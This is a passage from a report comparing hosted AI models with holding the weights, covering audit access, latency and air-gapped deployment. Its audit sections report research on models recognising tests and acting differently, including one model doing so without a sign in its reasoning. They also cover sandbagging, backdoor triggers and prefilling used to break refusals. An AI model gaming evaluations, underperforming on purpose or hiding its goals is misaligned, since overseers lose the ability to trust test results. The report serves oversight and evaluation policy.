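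Nguyen reports that the probes worked across several datasets. The probe results also suggested that existing deception tests, including some from the British evaluation organisation Apollo Research, already look more like tests to the model than like real use. Nguyen next used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Features related to testing were used to examine sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, on questions about hazardous knowledge. Steering against those features restored some of the lost performance. Nguyen names weak baselines and doubtful transfer to frontier models as limitations, so the result shows that the method is worth using but provides little evidence about how the strongest models behave.

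The blocked steps involve very little data. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for one token take about 16 kilobytes, less than a small photograph. The usual upgrades don't provide these activations, because managed fine-tuning returns a changed model behind the same interface and customers can't see inside a dedicated instance. Some providers sell an embedding service that returns a list of numbers for a text, but the numbers typically come from a separate model built for search.

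### What hosted interfaces show

Testers have made good use of the few things hosted services expose beyond the answer. For some models, OpenAI's API has returned the probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position, though not when the model reasons before answering. Anthropic's API has not returned them. A tester can use these probabilities to see a refusal weakening before it fails, for instance when the probability of "Sorry" falls from 99% to 60%.

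Providers have a security reason to limit access to token probabilities. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used them to reconstruct the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under 20 dollars. OpenAI and Google then restricted their APIs.

Prefilling lets the user write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. It is a quick test of how robust a refusal is, because a model that would normally decline may comply if its reply already begins with agreement. Anthropic long allowed prefilling but dropped it with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

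The third thing is the reasoning text, or chain of thought, that many models write before they answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have given customers summaries of it for their recent models, and Anthropic told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. Evaluators still have to negotiate for access to the raw version, which several of the agreements described below grant as a special privilege.

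None of the three gives a user the activations.

### Whether an audit needs more than questions and answers

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, January 2024) is the best-known case for deeper access. Testers cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of just 20 tokens. They must guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour only when a particular phrase appears.

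An outside tester also cannot tell whether the model or the provider's content filter refused a request, which matters to an agency that plans to install the same model without that filter.

Casper and colleagues add that the choice of test questions can bias the results. A developer who knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place. They also consider explanations unreliable when researchers base them only on a model's inputs and outputs.

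They sort techniques by the access each one needs:

| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Test questions, hand-written attacks, and attacks found on another model and tried on this one |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities, which can guide attacks |
| De facto white-box | Gradients, steering, interpretability and fine-tuning, all without being able to copy the weights |
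| White-box | The ability to copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results |

The third row matters most for a hosted user. It describes an arrangement in which the researcher can run any experiment on the provider's machine but cannot copy the weights. Casper and colleagues say this arrangement otherwise supports every technique that full white-box access does.

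The last row is an exception, because a copy of the weights often comes without any of the material listed there, and an evaluator working at the company may see that material without having a copy.

The strongest contrary case is Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which argues that auditors should always have at least black-box access, and that it has advantages over deeper access. Nobody can dispute that an answer came from the system, but people can disagree about what an activation means. Black-box audits also cost less, don't expose trade secrets, and still work after the developer changes the training method, so an auditor can run the same audit on competing products every year.

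An audit can be treated as a statistical test in which the law decides what to presume and how strong the evidence against it must be. New York City, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Suppose a tool recommends 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 240 of 1,000 equally qualified women. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one audit in 400. The auditor can report this without seeing the tool's weights.

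Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not supply what a court needs. For those questions, they suggest supplementing these tests with token probabilities or evidence from related open models.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest because they address different questions. The hiring audit is about how a system behaves on a known population of cases, which a large enough sample can show. The aim of a safety audit is often to determine whether any prompt could produce a disaster. Neither sampling nor deeper access can settle that, but deeper access makes the search for such a prompt far more efficient.

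Evaluation awareness has since strengthened the case for access. A statistical test assumes that the system behaves the same way in the audit as in use. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that a model capable of both deception and recognising tests could look harmless in an evaluation and behave differently once deployed. Apollo's business is evaluation and it gains from deeper access, but evidence from other sources supports the same conclusion.

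The clearest 2026 example concerns Mythos, an Anthropic model. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, reports that white-box work showed Mythos recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning text. The post is a second-hand account. The case also shows the weakness of hosted research, because a customer using the same model cannot repeat the experiment.

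The same post describes METR's review of a risk report on an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, called evaluation awareness its main concern about the tests. It rated itself "Uncertain" on the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals.

### Experiments on someone else's copy

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers study a model's internals without having a copy. Northeastern University in Boston developed NDIF with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation funded it.

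*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the service and NNsight, the free software it runs on. The researcher writes an experiment on their own computer, for example "save the activations after layer 40 and subtract this list of numbers from them". NNsight turns the instructions into a graph of operations and sends it to the server, which already has the model in memory. The server carries out the operations during a normal run and returns only the results the researcher asked for. Many people can share one copy of the model, and a job may last a fraction of a second.

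The method gives access to activations, gradients and weights, so all six steps of the probe experiment are possible. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-20B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, among its available models. NDIF's *Get Started* also lists several R1 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A graduate student can therefore run experiments on a model far too large for a laptop.

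Access is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users must be in education or research and have an American affiliation or collaborator. A ministry outside the United States would need an American partner, or it could install NNsight on its own hardware, as anyone may.

The service saves researchers the cost of hardware, but every model it names has public weights, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to study GPT-6 Astra or Claude. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents the same interface as a possible middle way between closed and open models, which could let outsiders modify how a hosted model runs without holding its weights. No technical feature of NNsight restricts it to open models, but a company would have to decide to connect a closed one.

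### Outside researchers and government institutes

Developers mostly help ordinary researchers by giving them free use of the public interface. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give API credits to academics and safety researchers. The credits let researchers send more prompts, but do not let them carry out any of the steps marked as blocked in the table above.

Selected testing organisations get more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* states that the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered subjects such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. According to questionnaire answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints as well as release candidates. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and the security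 firm Pattern Labs among its testers.

It also named the American and British government institutes for AI safety. Their access rests on voluntary agreements with the companies, and governments without such an institute have had little to bargain with. OpenAI said that it reports outside findings in its own documentation "where possible and relevant", so the company keeps part of the decision about what to publish. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American policy institute IAPS, contends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and Apollo all lack the time and access to test rigorously.

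METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a broader exercise in which each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chains of thought. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which confidential facts could go into the public one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators with access like that of its employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would match this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late, because incidents such as the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face arose much earlier in development.

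Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team's six members have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture is a serious limit on interpretability work, because a researcher tracing a circuit has to know how the model's parts connect.

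Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them. Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

The first report produced under the arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much the redactions can matter. It examined how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could help rival developers. METR listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds are missing but have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed.

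OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further terms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the rest in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Main restriction |
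|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months | OpenAI chooses which employees it may interview and can request redactions |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Model internals, in order to monitor and debug training | Internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own software | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |
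| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a separate test of monitoring planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, for six weeks from early December | It may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

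Only Goodfire's assignment centres on the model's internals, and OpenAI staff will be the main readers of its findings. The other three receive much of what Casper and colleagues called outside-the-box access. But none of these arrangements gives an outside body the right to probe a frontier model's activations and publish the results freely.

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and that OpenAI will decide on any request for more. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and can give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

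Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors may investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily, but concludes that the terms still fall short of what Altman promised. The published terms support that conclusion, since Transluce itself rejects the description "employee-like".

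### What stands between a customer and the activations

For most interpretability work on hosted models, the main obstacle is getting the provider's permission. NDIF runs experiments on the internals of Llama 3.1 405B for people who never receive its weights. Goodfire is to analyse the internals of OpenAI's unreleased models on OpenAI's premises, an arrangement that shows such work is technically possible even when the weights are closed and stay on the provider's servers.

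Part of the difficulty is engineering. Commercial servers process many customers' requests together and spread each model over many chips, and pausing to copy activations would slow them down. A provider could avoid this by running a separate copy for research, but it would have to pay for the extra hardware.

Security is the more serious objection. Carlini's experiment shows that even token probabilities can leak part of a model, and a researcher who runs their own code where the weights are stored could try to smuggle the weights out. Limiting output helps. If each experiment could return only 16 kilobytes, copying out an 810-gigabyte model would take about 50 million experiments. Such a limit would not protect small secrets, such as the number of layers. For especially sensitive work, Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* suggests a secure room like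 those governments use for classified documents.

Managed fine-tuning therefore recovers a small part of one method, the search for hidden knowledge, and a standard dedicated instance recovers none of the others. A state or large company can try to negotiate the rest. It would need the right to:

- save activations at any layer and change them during a run;
- compute gradients;
- fine-tune for testing without the usual content screening;
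- publish its conclusions, with redactions only for defined trade secrets.

The agreement should also fix the model version and how long the provider will keep it available, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that has been withdrawn.

A customer who cannot get these terms can study an open-weight model of similar design and check whether it behaves like the hosted one. Jailbreaks found this way sometimes work on both models. A probe trained on the open model does not transfer, because the directions it learned are specific to that model's weights. The customer therefore learns how such models can fail, but still has to test the hosted model without access to its internals.

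## Meeting a response-time requirement

Many users need a model's answers by a deadline, even if they never need to look inside it. A telephone assistant has to reply before the caller thinks the line is dead, and an emergency dispatcher needs a summary of a call while the crew can still act on it. A hosted model may be fast enough for these uses even if it runs on another continent, because distance is usually a small part of the delay.

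### The parts of the delay

A request travels to the data centre and waits for a free place on a server. The model then reads the prompt and writes the answer. The total time is

T = R + Q + I/r + O/g

where R is the network round trip, Q is the time in the queue, I is the number of input tokens, r is the reading speed, O is the number of output tokens and g is the generation speed, with both speeds in tokens per second. Reading is much faster than writing because GPUs can process the tokens of a prompt together, whereas each new token of the answer depends on the one before it.

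Engineers usually track two figures. *FairBatching* (2025), a paper on scheduling requests, defines time to first token as queueing time plus reading time, and time per output token as the average time the model spends writing each token. If a customer measures time to first token from their own office, it also includes the round trip. Most services can stream an answer, sending each token as soon as it is written, so a person reading the answer mostly notices the time to first token. A program that needs the complete answer has to wait for all of T.

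R has a physical minimum because light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. A signal from Sydney to California and back, about 12,000 kilometres each way, therefore takes at least 120 milliseconds. Real networks come close to this minimum. In June 2025, Microsoft measured a median round trip of 141 milliseconds between its data centres in eastern Australia and the western United States, and 13 milliseconds between Paris and the Netherlands.

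Routes can also slow down without warning. Verizon's *IP Latency Statistics* lists an average round trip between Singapore and Sydney of 93 milliseconds in August 2026 and 176 in October, above the company's own limit of 150.

### Three workloads and a control loop

The table applies the formula to three workloads, with a round trip of 120 milliseconds, no queue, a reading speed of 10,000 tokens per second and a generation speed of 50. The speeds and token counts are illustrative.

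| | Office answer | First sentence of a spoken reply | Agent making 200 calls in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per call | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Output tokens per call | 500 | 10 | 50 |
| Round trip | 0.12 s | 0.12 s | 24 s |
| Reading | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | 40 s |
| Generation | 10 s | 0.2 s | 200 s |
| Total | 10.32 s | 0.42 s | 264 s |
| Share due to the round trip | 1% | 29% | 9% |

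For the office answer, moving the server next door would save an eighth of a second, while raising the generation speed from 50 to 60 tokens per second would save about 1.7 seconds.

The spoken reply has much less time to spare. Suppose the designer allows 800 milliseconds between the end of the caller's sentence and the first sound of the reply, and speech recognition and synthesis take 350 of them. The model, including network travel, needs 420 of the remaining 450, so a wait of more than 30 milliseconds in the queue exceeds the limit. A server 13 milliseconds away would leave 137 for the queue. Over the satellite links that Verizon monitors in North America, the round trip alone takes 667 milliseconds.

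An agent is a program that carries out a task by calling a model repeatedly and using each reply to choose the next step, so its round trips add up. Software that opens a new encrypted connection for every call typically needs two extra round trips each time, which would turn the 24 seconds into 72. Keeping one connection open avoids this. An agent may also spend much of its time waiting for something other than the model, and holding the weights would not shorten that wait. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (Bian, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that fetching and processing pages took up to 53.7% of the total time for agents that search the web.

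Some deadlines are too short for any large model. A drone's flight controller adjusts the motors every few milliseconds, but a model that generates 50 tokens per second needs 20 milliseconds for a single token. Running the model on the drone would remove the network round trip but still be too slow, so users lose nothing on this task by relying on hosted access. Engineers use conventional control software or a small specialised network instead, and a large model can at most choose the destination.

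### How steady hosted models are

Queueing time is harder to predict than the round trip. In July 2025 Bian and colleagues sent the same questions to several hosted models once an hour for five days, asking for up to 512 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, run by the American hosting company Together AI, took between 6.5 and 450 seconds. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was far steadier, with a standard deviation of 3.7% of its average time, compared with 37% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that scarce GPUs or disturbances in the cloud network caused the delays, but could not see inside the services. They made about 120 calls per model, enough to find extreme cases but not to establish how common they are.

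Other customers' requests can also slow down an answer after it has begun. *Late but Valuable* (2026) describes a test on a shared server. When the background requests switched to a thinking mode, which adds a chain of thought, the time per token rose from 27–30 milliseconds to 42–70, but the time from scheduling to the first token stayed at about 2.2 seconds. A 500-token answer would take 21 to 35 seconds to generate, up from about 14. A customer who monitors only the time to first token would miss the slowdown.

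In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests from the last quarter of 2025 on AI Ping, a Chinese service that directs requests to companies hosting open-weight models. Requests followed the working day, with the fewest between 6 and 8 in the morning and the most between 3 and 4 in the afternoon. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of more than a million calls, while others with less traffic came close to 5%. Li and colleagues do not publish the threshold for "slow". Several of them work for AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that the choice of host matters.

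A busy service may give worse answers as well as slower ones. According to *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), measures that reduce latency under heavy load can lower output quality. A buyer who tests a model at night should therefore repeat the test on a weekday afternoon.

Outages cause the longest delays. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the availability of Anthropic's API at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. On its status page, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% for the 90 days to 26 August, or almost 12 hours of disruption. Its separate government service had no recorded downtime in that period, though lighter traffic could explain this. Shorter failures continued into the autumn, including one of 73 minutes that Anthropic logged on 16 November.

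OpenAI reported 99.99% uptime for its APIs between December 2025 and March 2026, but that figure is an average over all models, service tiers and types of error, so it can hide a serious problem with one model. On 27 July 2026, for example, two of OpenAI's smaller models had two hours of delays, timeouts and interrupted answers, according to OpenAI's *We’re seeing elevated latency, timeouts, and interrupted streaming* (2026).

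Downtime limits what a buyer can promise its own users. A service that is down 0.54% of the time cannot answer 99.9% of requests within two seconds, however fast it is when it is up. A buyer's own server fails too, and a buyer with only one machine may wait days for a spare part.

### What reserved capacity recovers

Reserved throughput mainly reduces the queue and the slowdown that other customers cause. In September 2025, Bian and colleagues measured OpenAI's priority processing, a related service that gives a customer's requests precedence for a higher price. GPT-4o's average response time fell from 9.39 to 5.08 seconds, and its standard deviation fell from 26% of the average to 16%.

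A customer can sometimes reduce the distance as well. In early 2025, Microsoft sold reserved capacity for GPT-4o either in one chosen region or as part of a larger pool, which could be global. A regional reservation suits a voice assistant better, because a global pool may send its requests to a distant data centre. However, the smallest regional purchase was more than three times as large as the smallest pooled one. A sealed installation on the customer's premises removes nearly all the distance, if the provider offers a suitable model that way.

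Reserved capacity does not prevent every delay. Microsoft describes a customer whose requests to GPT-4o mini normally finished in seconds but occasionally hit a 60-second limit. The reserved capacity was healthy throughout, and investigators traced the problem to another cause.

### What service agreements promise

Most customers have no guarantee of speed. Anthropic handles ordinary requests on a best-effort basis, according to its *Service tiers*. Its Priority Tier targets 99.5% uptime, down from the 99.9% it advertised in August 2025. Anthropic no longer sells this tier, and existing customers cannot use it for the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

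OpenAI promises more, but only to customers who pay extra. Its *Fast mode for API Customers*, formerly called priority processing, offers 99.9% uptime and, for GPT-5.6 Sol, a speed guarantee of "99% > 80 tokens per second". It has no speed guarantee for any GPT-6 model, so a customer who wants guaranteed speed has to use an older model. If a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may move the excess to standard processing.

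How a provider measures speed matters as much as the speed it guarantees. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, which covers reserved throughput, bases speed on the median request in each five-minute period, so almost half the requests in a period can be slower than the guaranteed speed without breaking the agreement. The guarantee is also in tokens per second, which doesn't limit the wait for the first token. Voice assistants need that wait to be short.

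Compensation for downtime is modest. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, says that Microsoft credits 10% of the month's charge for its OpenAI service when uptime falls below 99.9%, and 25% when it falls below 99%. Microsoft therefore owes nothing for up to 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A buyer with a strict deadline should ask for a limit on time to first token that covers 99% of requests, measured at the buyer's own connection, and for the right to end the contract if the provider keeps missing it.

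### What only a holder of the weights can change

Someone who holds the weights can put the model in the same building as the application, which cuts the network round trip to about a millisecond. They can also decide how many requests share each GPU, so that nobody else's work slows theirs down.

Holders of the weights can choose the hardware and the precision of the weights, which together limit the generation speed. For each token, the GPUs must read nearly all the weights of a model like Llama 3.1 405B from memory. An NVIDIA H200 reads about 4.8 terabytes per second, so eight of them can read the model's 810 gigabytes about 47 times per second, which limits ordinary generation of a single answer to about 47 tokens per second. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, a form of quantisation, shrinks the model to about 203 gigabytes and raises the limit to about 190 tokens per second.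 The answers may get slightly worse, but the holder can test whether that matters for the task. Customers of a hosted model get the precision the provider has chosen, and Li and colleagues warn that two hosts may run different versions under the same name.

Speculative decoding gets round the ceiling by producing several tokens for each pass through the weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps them up to the first one it rejects. If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the draft model guesses k tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

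(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With four guesses, an acceptance rate of 50% gives 1.9 tokens per pass, and 80% gives 3.4. The real gain is smaller because the draft model also takes time. A ministry could train a draft model on its own letters to raise the acceptance rate, but the two models have to run together because the method needs the large model's probabilities during generation. OpenAI has offered a narrow substitute on some models, letting the customer send text it expects to appear in the answer. This helps with small edits to a long document.

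Providers can use all these techniques too, often on better hardware, so a hosted model may well be faster than a user's own copy. In its fastest result, Together AI's service returned up to 512 tokens of Llama 3.1 405B in 6.5 seconds. For a full-length answer, that is about 79 tokens per second including network time, well above the 47 that eight H200s could generate at the original precision. Groq, an American company that designs its own chips for running models, sells reserved capacity for a few open-weight models with 99.9% uptime and a 99% "low latency guarantee". It leaves the details to a private agreement and accepts a prompt only if fewer than 8,192 of its tokens are not already stored.

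A user of an open-weight model can also look for a faster host without running the model themselves. Li and colleagues estimate that choosing among hosts raised the average generation speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% compared with the developer's own service, though they did not check whether the answers were equally good. Closed models are available from far fewer companies.

Hosted users therefore lose almost nothing in office work. Those running a voice assistant can recover the loss if the provider offers both a nearby region and reserved capacity for the model, and part of it if the provider offers only one. Users who need a particular chip, precision or draft model cannot recover the loss with a closed model.

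A buyer can find out which case applies before signing a contract by sending typical prompts every five minutes for two weeks from the place where the application will run. That gives about 4,000 measurements of the time to the first token and to the complete answer, enough to see how slow the slowest 1% of responses are.

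## Running the model without an outside connection

Users cannot reach a hosted model, however fast the service is, if their connection to the provider is down or they have none. Three groups of users have this problem, and each needs a different solution.

The first group works on closed networks. A defence ministry, an intelligence service or the operator of a nuclear plant may have its own data centre, with power, cooling and staff, but forbid connecting it to the internet. These users need a model that can run inside the network for years.

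Ships, embassies and teams in disaster areas usually have an outside connection, but it may fail when they need it most. They can use a hosted model while the connection works, but they need a backup that runs without it.

The last group needs a model that runs on a device a person can carry, such as a medic's tablet or a soldier's translation device. Memory and battery life limit what these devices can run.

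### How much memory the weights need

To run at a useful speed, a server has to keep all of a model's weights in its GPUs' memory. A model with N weights stored at b bits each needs

M = N × b / 8

bytes, plus working memory. Mistral gives the size of its Large 4 model as about 1.05 trillion weights. The table converts this into NVIDIA's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, and the newer B300, which has up to 288.

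| Precision | Weights | H200s needed | B300s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,100 GB | 15 | 8 |
| 8 bits | 1,050 GB | 8 | 4 |
| 4 bits | 525 GB | 4 | 2 |
| 4 bits with scaling factors | 591 GB | 5 | 3 |

The last row is closer to what happens in practice. A common method of quantisation splits the weights into blocks of 32 and finds the largest value in each block. If that value is 0.35, the software divides it by 7 to get a step of 0.05 and stores every weight in the block as a whole number of steps between −7 and 7. A weight of 0.12 becomes 2 steps, which the server later reads as 0.10. The software also stores each block's step, usually in 16 bits, which adds half a bit per weight. The extra 66 gigabytes make the model too large to fit on two B300s.

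Working memory mostly holds intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Llama 3.1 405B stores about half a megabyte per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 52 gigabytes. Newer designs need less. DeepSeek's V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, or about 7 gigabytes for the same conversation.

A server with eight B300s has about 2,300 gigabytes of memory. Loading the 1.05-trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight leaves about 1,250 gigabytes, enough for 24 such conversations at once if its notes are stored the way Llama's are, or nearly 180 if they are stored the way DeepSeek's are. Many very large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This makes them faster but does not reduce the memory they need, because the next token may need any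 of the weights.

An office sharing a frontier-sized model realistically needs at least one eight-GPU server. The server draws roughly 14 kilowatts before cooling, which a data centre can easily supply and a large ship may be able to, but a backpack power source cannot.

### Closed networks

A user who holds the weights of an open model can install it on a closed network without anyone's help, then run it with nothing further from outside. Staff check the files against the developer's published fingerprint and carry them in on a portable drive, as they do with Google's air-gapped software. Copying 1.05 terabytes to a drive that writes 500 megabytes per second takes 35 minutes.

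Users who want to run a closed model offline depend on what vendors will install. Google has the widest range of these products, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Google product | What AI it runs | Link to Google | Updates | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped racks | Gemini, plus open models that the customer loads | None | Operator carries them in | Google-supplied racks |
| Single "connected" server | Gemini; the documentation names 2.5 Flash | Stops after 30 minutes without one | Google | Certified server that the customer buys |
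| Portable appliance | Translation, speech and text recognition | None | Customer | One case of about 45 kg |
| Cloud Dedicated | Gemini planned, with no date | Can run for 12 months without one | Local partner, which can block them | A local partner's data centres |

Only the racks suit a closed network that has to run a large model. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*, they need no connection to manage any part of the system, and Google built them "to remain disconnected in perpetuity". The customer doesn't have to let Google's staff in either, because a third party can operate the system, according to Google Cloud's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*. Cirrascale also advertises Gemini for "fully air-gapped environments", so a buyer should ask which product in the table it would get.

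Even the smallest installation that can stay disconnected needs a lot of hardware. Deutsche Telekom's *Ultra secure air gapped Google Cloud hosted by T-Systems*, which dates from when the racks were called GDC Hosted, gives the minimum as four racks. The translation and speech services need a dedicated GPU node, and key management needs a cluster of three security modules from the French company Thales. The single server is much smaller, and Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* describes a per-server licence, but the server cannot stay disconnected.

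It is harder to find out which Gemini version a customer gets. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* reported in August 2025 that Gemini was generally available on the air-gapped product. thenote.app's *Run Gemini anywhere*, a third-party summary of the announcement, lists the versions as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Google had released both to all its cloud customers in June, about ten weeks earlier.

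Google has since been vaguer about which Gemini version air-gapped customers get. Sambi wrote in April 2026 that they already had support for the latest Flash models, but gave no version number. Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models*, the public list for the air-gapped product, contains two models that turn text into numbers for search and no Gemini models. The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026) covered Google's announcement of on-premises Gemini for India, but named a version, Gemini 3.5 Flash, only for the hosted service. A buyer should have the contract state the version and the maximum delay after public release.

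Gemini's weights stay sealed on the customer's premises, and a similar technique protects the customer's data. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) describes NVIDIA's technique for encrypting prompts and tuning data so that even the hardware's operators cannot read them. The mention of tuning data suggests that Google intends customers to tune Gemini on such machines, but a buyer on a closed network should confirm that tuning works offline.

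How the contract ends matters more here than with ordinary hosting, because Google cannot remotely switch off a disconnected machine. Google Cloud says Google's staff wipe the portable appliance when a customer returns it. Google also supplies the hardware in the racks, so a buyer should expect something similar and negotiate a transition period. A customer that keeps its own copies will not lose its documents, its tuning examples or the weights of any open models it loaded.

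Microsoft (2026) announced in February that its Azure cloud software could run fully disconnected, with the management system on a virtual machine at the customer's site. A component called Foundry Local runs the models. ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials* reports that only "qualified customers" get the large ones, on hardware from AMD or NVIDIA. Foundry Local has mostly offered open-weight models, such as Microsoft's own Phi family and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Customers can download these elsewhere, so Microsoft mainly sells the software around them. This arrangement is easier to leave than Google's, but it does not include OpenAI's strongest closed models.

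Other vendors reach closed networks by narrower routes:

- **Amazon** has run a Top Secret region for American intelligence agencies since 2014 and a Secret region since 2017. These are data centres that connect only to classified networks. The agencies are still hosted customers, since Amazon runs the models and decides when a new one arrives. Other governments cannot use these regions, though Australia commissioned a top-secret cloud of its own from Amazon in 2024.
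- **Anthropic** has supplied Claude to American classified networks through Amazon and the software company Palantir, an arrangement that later led to a dispute with the Pentagon.
- **OpenAI**'s o3 had been public for about four months when Los Alamos announced that it was running there, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5, that same month.
- **Mistral and Cohere**, a Canadian developer, sell models that customers run on their own machines. Cohere designed Command A, a model with 111 billion weights, to run on two GPUs. The customer usually has the files, and the contract limits their use. A buyer should check whether the software needs a licence key that expires.

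TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, written before Gemini became available on-premises, noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supported customers running their latest models that way. The Los Alamos transfer was a negotiated exception. A state without that kind of relationship is left with on-premises Gemini, an open-weight model or a contract with a smaller developer.

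### What NATO and the German armed forces bought

In November 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract worth several million dollars with the NATO Communication and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's computer systems. The agency was buying the air-gapped racks for classified work at the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, a site in Poland where NATO and Ukraine study the lessons of the war. Installation was planned for the following months.

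According to the announcement, the system has no connection to the internet or to Google's public cloud, and the data stays on NATO territory under the agency's direct control. Google promises "cutting-edge AI capabilities" but does not specify the model, the update schedule, the hardware or the terms for the end of the contract. NATO may have settled all of this privately, but the public record supports citing the deal as a precedent only for control of data, not for control of a model.

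The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, ordered the same product in 2025 through BWI, the state-owned company that runs their IT. They are to get two physically separate clouds in their own data centres, a separation meant to divide open from protected data, according to heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*. Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr* reports that the goal is to have both clouds working by the end of 2027. By then, a model that was current when BWI signed would be more than two years old. The order for such a system should therefore specify the model's age at delivery.

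American agencies also have to check that Gemini itself is authorised for their classified work, because the authorisation does not cover everything Google sells as Distributed Cloud air-gapped. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the components that the US Department of Defense has authorised at Impact Level 6, the level for information classified as Secret.

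Ordinary managed fine-tuning does not work on a closed network because it needs a connection to the provider. An air-gapped installation recovers part of the loss by letting staff prompt a strong closed model with no outside connection, but only in the version the vendor delivers and for as long as the contract and the hardware last. Holding the weights of an open model removes those limits, though the model may be weaker.

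### Sites whose link may fail

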